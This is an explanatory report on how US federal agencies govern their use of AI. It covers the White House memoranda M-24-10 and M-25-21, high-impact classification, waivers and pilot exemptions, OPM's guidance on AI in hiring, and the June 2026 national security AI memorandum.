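# Does faster AI adoption by US federal agencies weaken the oversight that procedure provides?

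## How federal agencies adopt AI and what procedure is meant to do

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from spotting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) takes both examples from the agencies' own public lists. Before an agency uses such a system, its staff must decide how risky the use is, a senior official must accept the security risk, and, for riskier uses, someone must write an assessment of the likely effects. The agency must also tell the public that the use exists. Some of these duties come from statutes, and others come from presidential orders and White House memoranda, which a later president can rewrite.

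Three administrations in a row have pressed agencies to adopt AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), and agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has also told them to remove requirements that slow adoption. The dispute is over whether agencies can do that without losing the scrutiny those requirements provide.

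### The offices involved

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets management rules for the rest of the executive branch, mostly by memorandum. These memoranda bind agencies. When OMB (2024) answered public comments on its first AI memorandum, it cited a longstanding authority to set binding government-wide policy on information technology, alongside newer statutes about AI. Some commenters had wanted more consequences for agencies that fail to comply. Friedler and Selbst call such memoranda "intermediate instruments": they turn the broad principles of an executive order into instructions specific enough for an agency to follow and for OMB to check. (Friedler helped with the Biden administration's version while she worked in the White House science office.)

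The rules now in force are in OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. Under it, every agency has a Chief AI Officer, who promotes AI adoption and advises the head of the agency on it. The same officer oversees compliance with the risk rules, keeps the list of AI uses, and may waive safeguards, and these duties can conflict with promoting adoption. Large agencies also have a governance board under the deputy secretary, with members from the privacy, civil rights, legal and cybersecurity offices.

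The General Services Administration (GSA) is the government's central buyer. It negotiates software prices for all agencies through its OneGov program and offers them a shared platform, USAi, for trying out AI models. It also runs FedRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud services so that many agencies can reuse the same review.

Auditors do much of the checking afterwards. Inspectors general audit and investigate from inside the agencies, with some independence from the leadership. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies on behalf of Congress. Both publish findings and recommendations, but neither can switch a system off, so the agency or Congress has to act on them. Judges can order an agency to stop, but only when someone with a legal claim sues. The AI orders and memoranda are little help to such a person because they contain a disclaimer that they create no rights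 for the public. A rejected job applicant who suspects that an agency never tested its screening software has to rely on other law, such as the Privacy Act, a civil rights statute or the Administrative Procedure Act.

### The statutes and executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. The text in the Federal Register (2020) sets out nine principles for federal AI, including that it should be lawful, accurate, secure, traceable and regularly monitored. The order was also the first to require agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Agencies had 120 days after finishing their inventories to plan how to correct or retire any application that conflicted with the order. The order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, research, or the AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors.

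The AI in Government Act became law later the same month. Congress gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on agency use of AI and required it to publish a draft for public comment first. Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for following the memorandum, and OMB must update the memorandum every two years for ten years. The act also set up an AI Center of Excellence at GSA for five years to help agencies adopt AI. The memorandum was due in September 2021, but OMB issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

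In December 2022, before OMB had written the memorandum, Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which directed OMB to draw on the principles of the 2020 order when writing it. The Act also put the inventory into statute, so no president can abolish it by order, but the statutory duty lasts only five years and will lapse in early 2028 unless Congress renews it. The Act again left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it let OMB's director decide how agencies publish their inventories.

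President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, followed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). GAO (2025) counted over 100 requirements in the order. One required OMB to set minimum risk-management practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and OMB did so in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024.

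President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI. Officials also had to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order. If they found an obstacle to the new policy that they could not remove at once, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

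M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025. The revocation had removed one of the legal grounds for an AI memorandum, but the two statutes still required one, which may help explain why OMB rewrote the rules instead of withdrawing them. Friedler and Selbst find more continuity than change between the two memoranda, since M-25-21 kept Chief AI Officers, inventories and minimum practices. The White House has since added an industry accord and an executive order on what it calls "super intelligence". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

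### One tool from purchase to audit

Suppose an agency wants software that reads the résumés of job applicants and summarizes how well each one meets the minimum qualifications.

An agency can write AI software itself or buy it. Brookings found that agencies gave no details of how the system was developed for most of the uses they reported in 2025, but that contractors were involved in about 63% of the uses with such details, and in 72% of those in full deployment. An agency that buys a system may never see its code or training data. In that case, OMB has the agency test the system from the outside, either by querying it and observing the answers or by sending the vendor test data and getting back the results.

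Officials then decide whether the use is high-impact, which determines whether the minimum practices apply. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to a job. Screening applicants is on OMB's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

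A senior official accepts the security risk of running the information system by signing an authorization to operate. If the vendor hosts the software in the cloud, the agency can draw on a FedRAMP review. OMB treats the authorization as separate from the acceptance of AI risk, and neither replaces the other. The software could be secure against intruders and still misread résumés. Because résumés contain personal data, the agency may also have to complete a privacy impact assessment under the E-Government Act of 2002.

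If the use is high-impact, staff test the software before deployment and complete an AI impact assessment. The assessment covers the purpose, the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who had no part in the development reviews it and notes any gaps, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

The agency can now deploy the tool. It has to train the people who use the summaries, keep monitoring the software, and give rejected applicants a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. If the tool does not meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must stop using it. Notice and comment applies only if the agency also has to change a regulation. In that case, the agency publishes the proposed rule, takes public comments and answers them before the rule binds anyone.

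The agency updates its use-case inventory at least once a year, sends it to OMB and posts a public version. A tool bought and launched between two inventories can be in use for months before outsiders can read about it. GAO or the inspector general may audit it even later, or not at all, because they choose what to examine.

### Four kinds of streamlining

Officials use the word "streamlining" for changes that have little in common.

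An agency can speed up a procedural step without removing it. In March 2025, GSA began redesigning FedRAMP, the federal security review for cloud services, under the name FedRAMP 20x. Cloud services still go through a review, but it uses automated evidence and takes less time.

The government can also apply a procedural step to fewer systems. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, did this for résumé software in August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM's director advised agencies that several common uses of AI in hiring, including résumé screening, are generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and reaches a conclusion from it. If officials merely ratify the AI's output, OPM considers the use high-impact. The written minimum practices for high-impact AI are unchanged, but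 fewer tools have to meet them.

A Chief AI Officer may waive a minimum practice for one particular use after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. With a waiver, the résumé tool would still be high-impact but would go without, say, an appeals process. Pilot programs of limited size and length have a separate exemption, which the officer must certify.

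An agency can also skip the step. According to Brookings, inventory entries for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the information about safeguards that OMB requires. Agencies may have tested some of these systems without reporting it. The inventories also leave out AI that agencies deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting effort.

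These changes differ in the records they leave. A faster review still leaves a review on file. An agency that grants a waiver must put its reasons in writing, report them to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary. It must also document any decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and publish a summary of that decision. A skipped step may leave no record, in which case it will be found only if someone looks for it.

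### When a step amounts to oversight

A form that nobody reads can take as long to fill in as one that stops a bad project. Three questions help to tell them apart:

- What information does the step produce that would not otherwise exist?
- Who can stop the project on the strength of it?
- Who outside the agency can see the result?

The impact assessment for the résumé software gives the agency useful information but does little to stop a flawed project. Testing might reveal that the software overlooks military experience when applicants describe it in unusual words, which the agency would be unlikely to learn from the vendor's brochure. The independent reviewer can record the flaw but cannot veto the project. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official may sign anyway. Outsiders see little of this because OMB requires agencies to publish an inventory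 entry but not the assessment itself.

To compile an AI inventory, staff mostly write down what someone in the agency already knows, and listing a tool does not stop the agency from using it. But outsiders can read the result, and Brookings could count the missing safeguards only because agencies had to publish their inventories.

### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also does harm and that much procedure adds little protection. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk. OPM uses hiring as its example. In *hey siri hire a federal employee*, a blog post that accompanied the August 2026 memorandum, OPM says that the average federal hire takes 87 days and that agencies had held back from AI because they were "overly cautious" in reading the high-impact standard.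 OPM also points out that hiring law still applies to tools outside the high-impact category, so agencies must apply veterans' preference correctly, keep each hiring action auditable and give applicants a way to seek reconsideration. In responses to a White House request for comments, which Brookings reviewed, companies and others complained that security authorization assesses a system at one moment and that major changes typically trigger a reassessment, which suits software that rarely changes better than AI models that change often.

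Defenders of the procedure answer that its safeguards matter most where an AI system shapes a decision without formally making it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made this case in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). He welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that software that assesses and recommends candidates can still escape the minimum practices, even though it will strongly influence who gets the job. He added that agencies can still use a tool labeled high-impact, with safeguards. Brookings also urges caution because administrators can trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step when it goes wrong, but may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system suggested denying someone a benefit. It cites failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused people serious financial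 and psychological hardship and, in the Dutch case, helped bring down the government.

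## The White House rules on risky AI uses and what the 2025 rewrite changed

Most of the safeguards in this dispute come from about five pages in the appendix to M-25-21. There, OMB sets out the steps the résumé tool would go through: classification, the minimum practices, acceptance of the remaining risk, and shutdown if the practices are not in place. The same pages describe two exceptions to the practices, one for pilots and one by waiver.

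### From classification to shutdown

A use is high-impact if it meets two conditions. The AI's output must be a principal basis for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government services
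- health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and screening job applicants. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies don't have to apply the minimum practices to other uses, such as a tool that drafts routine emails, but the ordinary rules on security and privacy still apply.

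For a high-impact use, the agency has to do seven things:

1. Staff test the AI before deployment and prepare plans to reduce the risks they expect in real use.
2. They complete an AI impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically.
3. After deployment, they monitor the AI for declining performance, security problems and possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
4. The agency trains the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and act on it.
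5. It provides human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm.
6. It gives the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It lets users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate, and takes that feedback into account.

Friedler and Selbst distinguish strict requirements, such as testing before deployment, from practices that agencies apply only "where appropriate", such as seeking public feedback. An agency that decides feedback would be inappropriate for a fraud-detection tool can skip that practice and still comply.

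OMB encourages agencies to have the risk acceptance signed by someone accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. That person probably knows the tool well but also has the most to gain from launching it.

In Canada, by contrast, who must approve a system depends on its risk score, as Friedler and Selbst describe. Agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces the score. An assistant deputy minister can approve systems at the two lowest risk levels, the head of the department must approve the third, and the Treasury Board, Canada's counterpart to OMB, must approve the highest. Canadian agencies also publish their assessments. But they can lower a system's score by adding safeguards, so they can trade one protection against another, while US agencies have to provide every required protection. Friedler and Selbst do not say which approach is better.

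If a use of AI does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", but it does not have to shut down the rest of the system. For example, an agency with faulty software for summarizing résumés could turn off the summaries and keep accepting applications through the same website. OMB can ask for proof of compliance at any time, including in periodic reviews and through the annual inventory. But the agency first judges its own compliance, and M-25-21 contains no penalty for an agency that leaves non-compliant AI running.

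### Pilots and waivers

Pilot programs are exempt from all seven minimum practices if they meet four conditions. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration. The Chief AI Officer must certify that it may go forward, and the agency must keep a central record of the certification. When possible, the people who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

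OMB does not specify how many people or months count as "limited". The Chief AI Officer also does not have to report a pilot to OMB within a set time or publish the reasons for it. An agency could therefore use new résumé software on real applicants to one of its offices before completing an impact assessment. If the agency could not arrange an opt-out, the applicants would be unable to decline.

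Waivers require more paperwork. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer can grant one. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The report to OMB, due within 30 days, must include the supporting evidence. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if the AI or its setting changes significantly. The agency publishes a summary of each waiver, as far as law and policy allow, or states publicly that it has none.

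OMB does not have to approve a waiver, and an agency can renew one indefinitely. The main restraint on waivers is that the Chief AI Officer must give reasons that OMB and the public can read. The pilot exemption has no such requirement, so an agency in a hurry has an incentive to call its first deployment a pilot.

### What OMB changed

When OMB issued M-25-21, agencies had spent about a year under OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024). The two memoranda have nearly identical waiver rules. M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, although Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described the public disclosure of waivers as new. The table compares the main provisions.

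| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Number of minimum practices | Nine for both categories, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
| Testing, impact assessment and monitoring | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to stop non-compliant uses | Yes | Yes |
| Human review and appeals | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
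| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Rights-impacting AI | No |
| Opt-out in favor of a human | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | No |
| Comparison of performance across demographic groups | Rights-impacting AI | No explicit duty |
| General exemption for pilots | No | Yes, with conditions |

The drop from fifteen practices to seven overstates the change because OMB combined several overlapping duties. Friedler and Selbst find that the two memoranda cover largely the same AI systems. The single category may also be simpler to use because agencies now make one determination instead of two, and one specialist quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* expected it to be "significantly easier" for them. On paper, the merger also extended some protections, since appeals and public feedback used to apply only to rights-impacting AI.

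The loss of individual notice is more serious. Under M-24-10, an agency had to tell people when its use of AI led to a decision against them, such as denying them benefits or finding a transaction fraudulent. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. M-25-21 still gives people a chance to appeal, but they may not know that AI played a part. Someone who loses a benefit will usually learn of the loss and can contest it on other grounds, but is less likely to ask whether the software misread the file.

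M-24-10 also required agencies to let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human, with large exceptions. The requirement did not apply to AI used solely to detect fraud or investigate crimes, for example, and the Chief AI Officer could waive it if it would impose undue hardship on the agency. Friedler and Selbst see the loss of both duties as part of a shift away from individual rights and toward managing a system's overall risk.

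Friedler and Selbst also find that OMB narrowed the protections against discrimination. Under M-24-10, agencies had to check whether rights-impacting AI performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and whether it could use other data as a stand-in for a trait such as race. They then had to mitigate harmful bias as well as unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 contains neither the word "equity" nor the word "bias". Agencies must look for effects that may violate civil rights law and make "appropriate mitigations", a phrase Friedler and Selbst consider vague enough to let officials do very little. They concede that some of the deleted text could have been redundant once the two categories became one. But they think OMB probably meant to weaken the protections, because it removed both words and limited the concern to discrimination that is already illegal. They think the narrowing is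 worse because President Trump has rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its effects.

The agency's independent reviewer has less to do as well. Under M-24-10, the reviewer had to make sure the system worked as intended and its expected benefits outweighed its potential risks. The agency had to build this evaluation into a release or oversight process, such as the authorization to operate. OMB told agencies not to use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. Under M-25-21, the reviewer only notes concerns and gaps for the official who accepts the risk. The new memo does make responsibility clearer in one respect, because that official must sign the assessment. M-24-10 did not list a signature among the assessment's contents.

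OMB also made it easier to take a use off the presumed list. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do so, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" documents the decision and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official at any time and shares the decision with OMB on request. However, a summary table at the end of M-25-21 still lists these decisions among the things agencies report directly to OMB.

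The presumption is narrower. M-24-10 applied it to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, so software that ranked job applicants would probably have qualified even if a manager made the final choice. M-25-21 applies it only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. That is most of what an agency would have to determine if there were no presumption. OMB also shortened the list. Friedler and Selbst note that it dropped election infrastructure and a range of uses in education, and Brookings notes that it also dropped the copying of a person's likeness without consent. These uses can still be high-impact if they meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they are.

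### How far the continuity goes

Friedler and Selbst attribute the continuity mainly to necessity, since any administration needs an intermediate instrument of this kind. They also point to people who worked on AI policy in more than one administration, and suggest that OMB would not have wanted to repeat the work of drafting a memorandum and taking public comments on it. OMB did cut the text by about a third, from roughly 14,700 words to 9,700, and Friedler and Selbst often cannot tell whether a deletion was meant to change policy or just shorten the document. Friedler worked on the original, so she may be inclined to see its influence in the replacement. But FedScoop also reported in 2025 that the new category and process were similar to the old ones, and that agencies would again have to end uses that did not comply. The main difference it noted was that OMB gave agencies another year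 to halt those uses, which they were supposed to have done by December 2024.

The opening pages of M-25-21 differ from the rules in its appendix. In those pages, OMB orders agencies to "remove unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" that inhibit innovation, without saying which requirements it means. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Chief AI Officers become "change agents and AI advocates", whose work includes promoting the adoption of lower-risk AI. The White House also promises to hold agencies accountable through existing processes for government technology "instead of creating new layers of approvals".

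The minimum practices remain mandatory, so these instructions mainly affect the requirements that agencies have added themselves. M-24-10 also required agencies to go beyond the minimum practices by identifying and addressing risks specific to each use, but M-25-21 only encourages this. Agencies may still develop their own practices, but an official who proposes an extra check now has to explain why it is not one of the bureaucratic requirements that OMB wants to remove. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that protections could become uneven across agencies.

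Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported in October that the Department of Homeland Security's Chief AI Officer can now waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its bans on particular uses, and that the provision alarmed experts. M-25-21 has no list of banned uses, so OMB's conditions for waivers do not protect the department's bans. Those conditions should still apply whenever the officer waives one of the seven minimum practices.

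Friedler and Selbst are right that the structure survived, but they are comparing texts, and an agency can follow much the same text with more or less care. Most of the lost provisions gave outsiders information about the AI or made it harder for an agency to approve its own project. Quinn Anex-Ries, the advocate who criticized OPM's hiring guidance, told IAPP in 2025 that he saw "clear tension" between the aims of the new memoranda and the government's reported use of AI. He cited reports that DOGE had used AI to help decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs.

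OMB has also added some requirements through its memoranda on buying AI. M-25-22, issued alongside M-25-21, requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. According to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*, agencies must bring legal, privacy and technical staff together before a purchase. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued in December 2025, set standards of accuracy and ideological neutrality for language models. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies and give users a way to report violations.

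### National security and intelligence

M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. The term comes from federal information security law and includes, broadly, systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons, as well as those that handle classified information. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices for their other AI either, though OMB encourages them to. The Defense Department must follow the practices for its other AI, such as software for hiring civilian staff, but does not have to list its individual uses in an inventory. M-24-10 had the same gaps, but it partly made up for the missing inventory by requiring annual totals, including the number of unlisted uses that affected rights or safety. OMB dropped that requirement from M-25-21.

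President Trump set separate policy for national security AI on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave the Defense Department and agencies with intelligence functions 120 days to revise their purchasing processes so they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors.

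The memorandum also requires national security agencies to test and validate AI systems, and it keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. The president gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. He gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in these systems. The policy was to match M-25-21 as closely as possible, "to the extent appropriate". But he rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum and its associated guidance immediately, so agencies could have spent up to three months without a government-wide replacement.

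Agencies must ensure that no vendor can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with vendors that repeatedly act against the new policy. An agency can make an exception for a vendor it needs, but for no more than a year. The head of the agency must personally report the exception to the White House within 30 days. These limits are tighter than those on a waiver of the minimum practices, which has no final expiry date.

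In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz connect the vendor provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Such terms are a private check on the government. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, but he wants Congress to put the limits into law. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change" from the Biden policy, but he questions whether this White House will carry out the accountability provisions as written. The privacy group EPIC is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on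 AI* (2026), calling the language on constitutional rights and civil liberties "lip service".

Outsiders will find it hard to settle that disagreement because the memorandum does not require agencies to publish their AI uses, and part of the policy was to go into a classified annex. Most of the checks are made within the chain of command, so a commander who deploys an AI system too early answers mainly to superiors under the same orders to move quickly.

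M-25-21 remained the standard for civilian agencies after its first year. The president modeled the June 2026 national security policy on it. In August, FedScoop reported, OPM advised agencies on which hiring tools were likely to fall outside the memo's high-impact category.

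## Deciding which uses count as high-impact

An agency that decides an AI use is not high-impact can skip all seven of M-25-21's minimum practices without a waiver, though other laws may still require it to test the tool or hear appeals. For 2025, agencies designated 445 uses as high-impact, about one in eight of those they reported. Many of the rest are back-office tools that need no special safeguards. Tools that influence an important decision without formally making it are harder to classify.

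The designation also affects what the public can see. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they have uses of common commercial software instead of describing each one. But they must list every high-impact use individually, even if the software is an ordinary commercial product. If staff use an office chatbot to summarize disability claims and the agency decides that this is not high-impact, that use may never appear in the public inventory.

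### The definition and the list

Some commenters on OMB's November 2023 draft of M-24-10 wanted an exhaustive list of risky uses, and others wanted graded tiers like those in the European Union's AI Act. OMB rejected both in its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), arguing that no list could cover everything federal agencies do and that the risk of a use depends heavily on its context. OMB instead combined a general definition, which can cover uses missing from any list, with a list of uses that agencies must presume to be covered, so that staff don't have to argue over the obvious ones. It kept that design in M-25-21.

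An official applying the definition has to determine whether a decision has a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services, and whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for that decision. The first is usually clear when the decision concerns a job or a benefit. The second is harder to determine because OMB does not define "a principal basis". The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so a score from AI software could count alongside an interview. However, OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision.

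Suppose a lending agency uses software that scores loans for signs of fraud. If staff cancel every loan above a certain score, the score is plainly a principal basis for the cancellations. If they only use the scores to choose which files to open first, its role is less clear. An investigator may find independent evidence of fraud in a file and cite only that evidence, but might never have opened the file without the score.

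Under OMB's M-25-21, a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, so an employee's approval of the output doesn't rule it out. OMB also recognizes that AI can create risks even if it "merely informs" a decision, or if the people involved don't know how much it influenced them. OMB therefore recognizes a broader set of risks than its test for requiring safeguards covers.

An official who rebuts the presumption that a listed use is high-impact must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer, but OMB does not specify what evidence the explanation must contain. In 2024, OMB also required the officer to reconsider such a decision if the conditions of use changed significantly, but M-25-21 omits that requirement.

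The 2025 presumption covers only AI that is a principal basis for a decision, so an official could also conclude that it doesn't apply to a particular use and send the Chief AI Officer nothing. In its hiring guidance, however, OPM presumes that résumé screening is high-impact and expects a written explanation from any agency that disagrees.

### Whether the 2025 test is narrower

Published accounts of the 2024 test appear to conflict. Brookings says the Biden administration was concerned with AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while the Trump administration uses a "principal basis" test. But Friedler and Selbst quote "principal basis" from the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum as well.

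Both phrases are in M-24-10. OMB used "principal basis" to define rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and told agencies to look for it when assessing a use. It used "control or significantly influence" in the appendix of presumed uses. Brookings is therefore comparing the 2024 presumption with the 2025 definition. The definition's central test stayed the same, but OMB narrowed the presumption.

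That change could still affect how agencies read the definition. In 2024, OMB wrote that the listed uses "in general meet the definition". On that reading, software that significantly influences a hiring decision would usually be a principal basis for it. M-25-21 contains no such statement, which makes it easier for an agency to read the same words more narrowly.

### How agencies have classified their uses

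Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to check whether their designations had changed. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent designation in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies justified the downgrade by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies upgraded eight other uses, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

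So most agencies did not use the new memorandum to reclassify their existing systems wholesale. But Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024. The others may have ended or continued under new names. The comparison also excludes most of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025 and any new tools that agencies never classified as high-impact.

High-impact uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, though their number rose. The falling share is weak evidence that agencies classified uses more loosely, because they also reported many more low-risk tools. FedScoop highlighted the growth of NASA's inventory, and NASA designated only one of its 425 uses as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

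Rebuttals of the presumption are more direct evidence. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026, includes 110 uses that agencies marked as presumed high-impact but not high-impact. Its totals for all uses and for high-impact uses match those from Brookings, which suggests that its compilers copied the data correctly. By this count, agencies rebutted the presumption about once for every four uses they designated as high-impact. Some of these rebuttals may be sound, and the total excludes any listed use for which an official decided that the presumption did not apply.

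Agencies differ greatly in how many of their uses they designate as high-impact. In the register, the Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 out of 367, while the Department of Health and Human Services has two out of 447. Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system, so it should have more. But Brookings counted 89 uses at Health and Human Services that support health and medical services, and it would be surprising if only two of the department's uses had a significant effect on people.

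OMB leaves each Chief AI Officer to set up a process for classifying uses, and the processes vary. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), a working group at the Energy Department wrote a checklist. At the Transportation Department, a committee advises the chief data and AI officer on possible effects on rights and safety. The Export-Import Bank and two financial regulators reported no high-impact uses. Classifications can change between inventories, as they did at Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency in April 2026.

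### AI that helps evaluate job applicants

OPM's August 2026 memorandum on hiring shows in detail how an agency can take a listed use out of the high-impact category. OPM wrote it partly because personnel office employees who try AI risk being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. OPM wanted to give these employees a "documented, defensible route" to using AI.

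Suppose 300 people apply for a job that requires a year of budget experience, and the agency uses AI to check their résumés. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency then has to determine whether the AI's output is a principal basis for accepting or rejecting applicants.

OPM looks at what "in fact supplies the justification" for the decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence and reasons from it to a conclusion, OPM considers that review the basis for the decision, not the AI's output. An agency must be able to show from its records that the official exercised independent judgment, because human oversight alone is not enough.

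The conditions depend on what the software does:

- **Summarizing résumés:** The official must review the whole application, not just the summary, and justify the decision from the underlying documents. The software must identify the documents it relied on, and the agency must check its accuracy through sampling.
- **Proposing rejections or matches:** The stated reasons must cite specific application material, and the official must record an independent conclusion in the file.
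- **Scoring or ranking applicants:** An official must be able to trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and confirm that the plan produces that score.

Suppose the software proposes to reject an applicant because her résumé shows only eight months of budget experience. An official who reads the full application might find another four months under a military posting and keep her under consideration. If the application shows no further experience, the official can reject her and cite the résumé. In either case, OPM would generally not count the AI's output as a principal basis for the decision. But if the official just copies the software's reason into the file, OPM wants the agency to treat the use as high-impact.

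An agency that concludes the use is not high-impact must document its reasons and send them to the Chief AI Officer. OPM supplies a template for this, with blanks for the facts of the agency's process and a checkbox for the result. The template includes a promise to revisit the decision if an audit shows that officials are not reviewing applications as described. OPM consulted OMB on the memorandum but presents these assessments as its own views and leaves the decision to each agency.

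Quinn Anex-Ries, who objected that influential hiring tools can still fall outside the safeguards, also told FedScoop that a number of agencies had already used similar reasoning in their inventories, often concluding that a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't directly make the decision. OPM's test is stricter, since it also covers decisions that a human only nominally makes. But it focuses on the justification for a decision, whereas Anex-Ries is concerned with what influences the outcome. A low score could make an official read an application less charitably, even if the official then finds reasons in the résumé for rejecting it.

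M-24-10 called this tendency to favor a computer's suggestions "automation bias" and required agencies to train staff to combat it. OPM tries to guard against it by requiring that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents alone. That is hard to verify once the official has seen the AI's answer. Omissions are also easy to miss. If the software overlooks the applicant's military posting, an official who checks only the passages it cites will find them accurate and won't learn of the posting.

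The most serious problem is that the agency has to classify the tool before it knows how officials will use it. Testing and monitoring could show whether they read all 300 applications, but M-25-21 requires these checks only if the use is high-impact. OPM's sampling and audits could fill part of that gap, but OPM says it does not intend to impose stricter requirements than OMB's. OPM also wants to cut the average hiring time from 87 days to 80, which discourages careful review because an official who reads every application in full saves less time than one who trusts the summaries.

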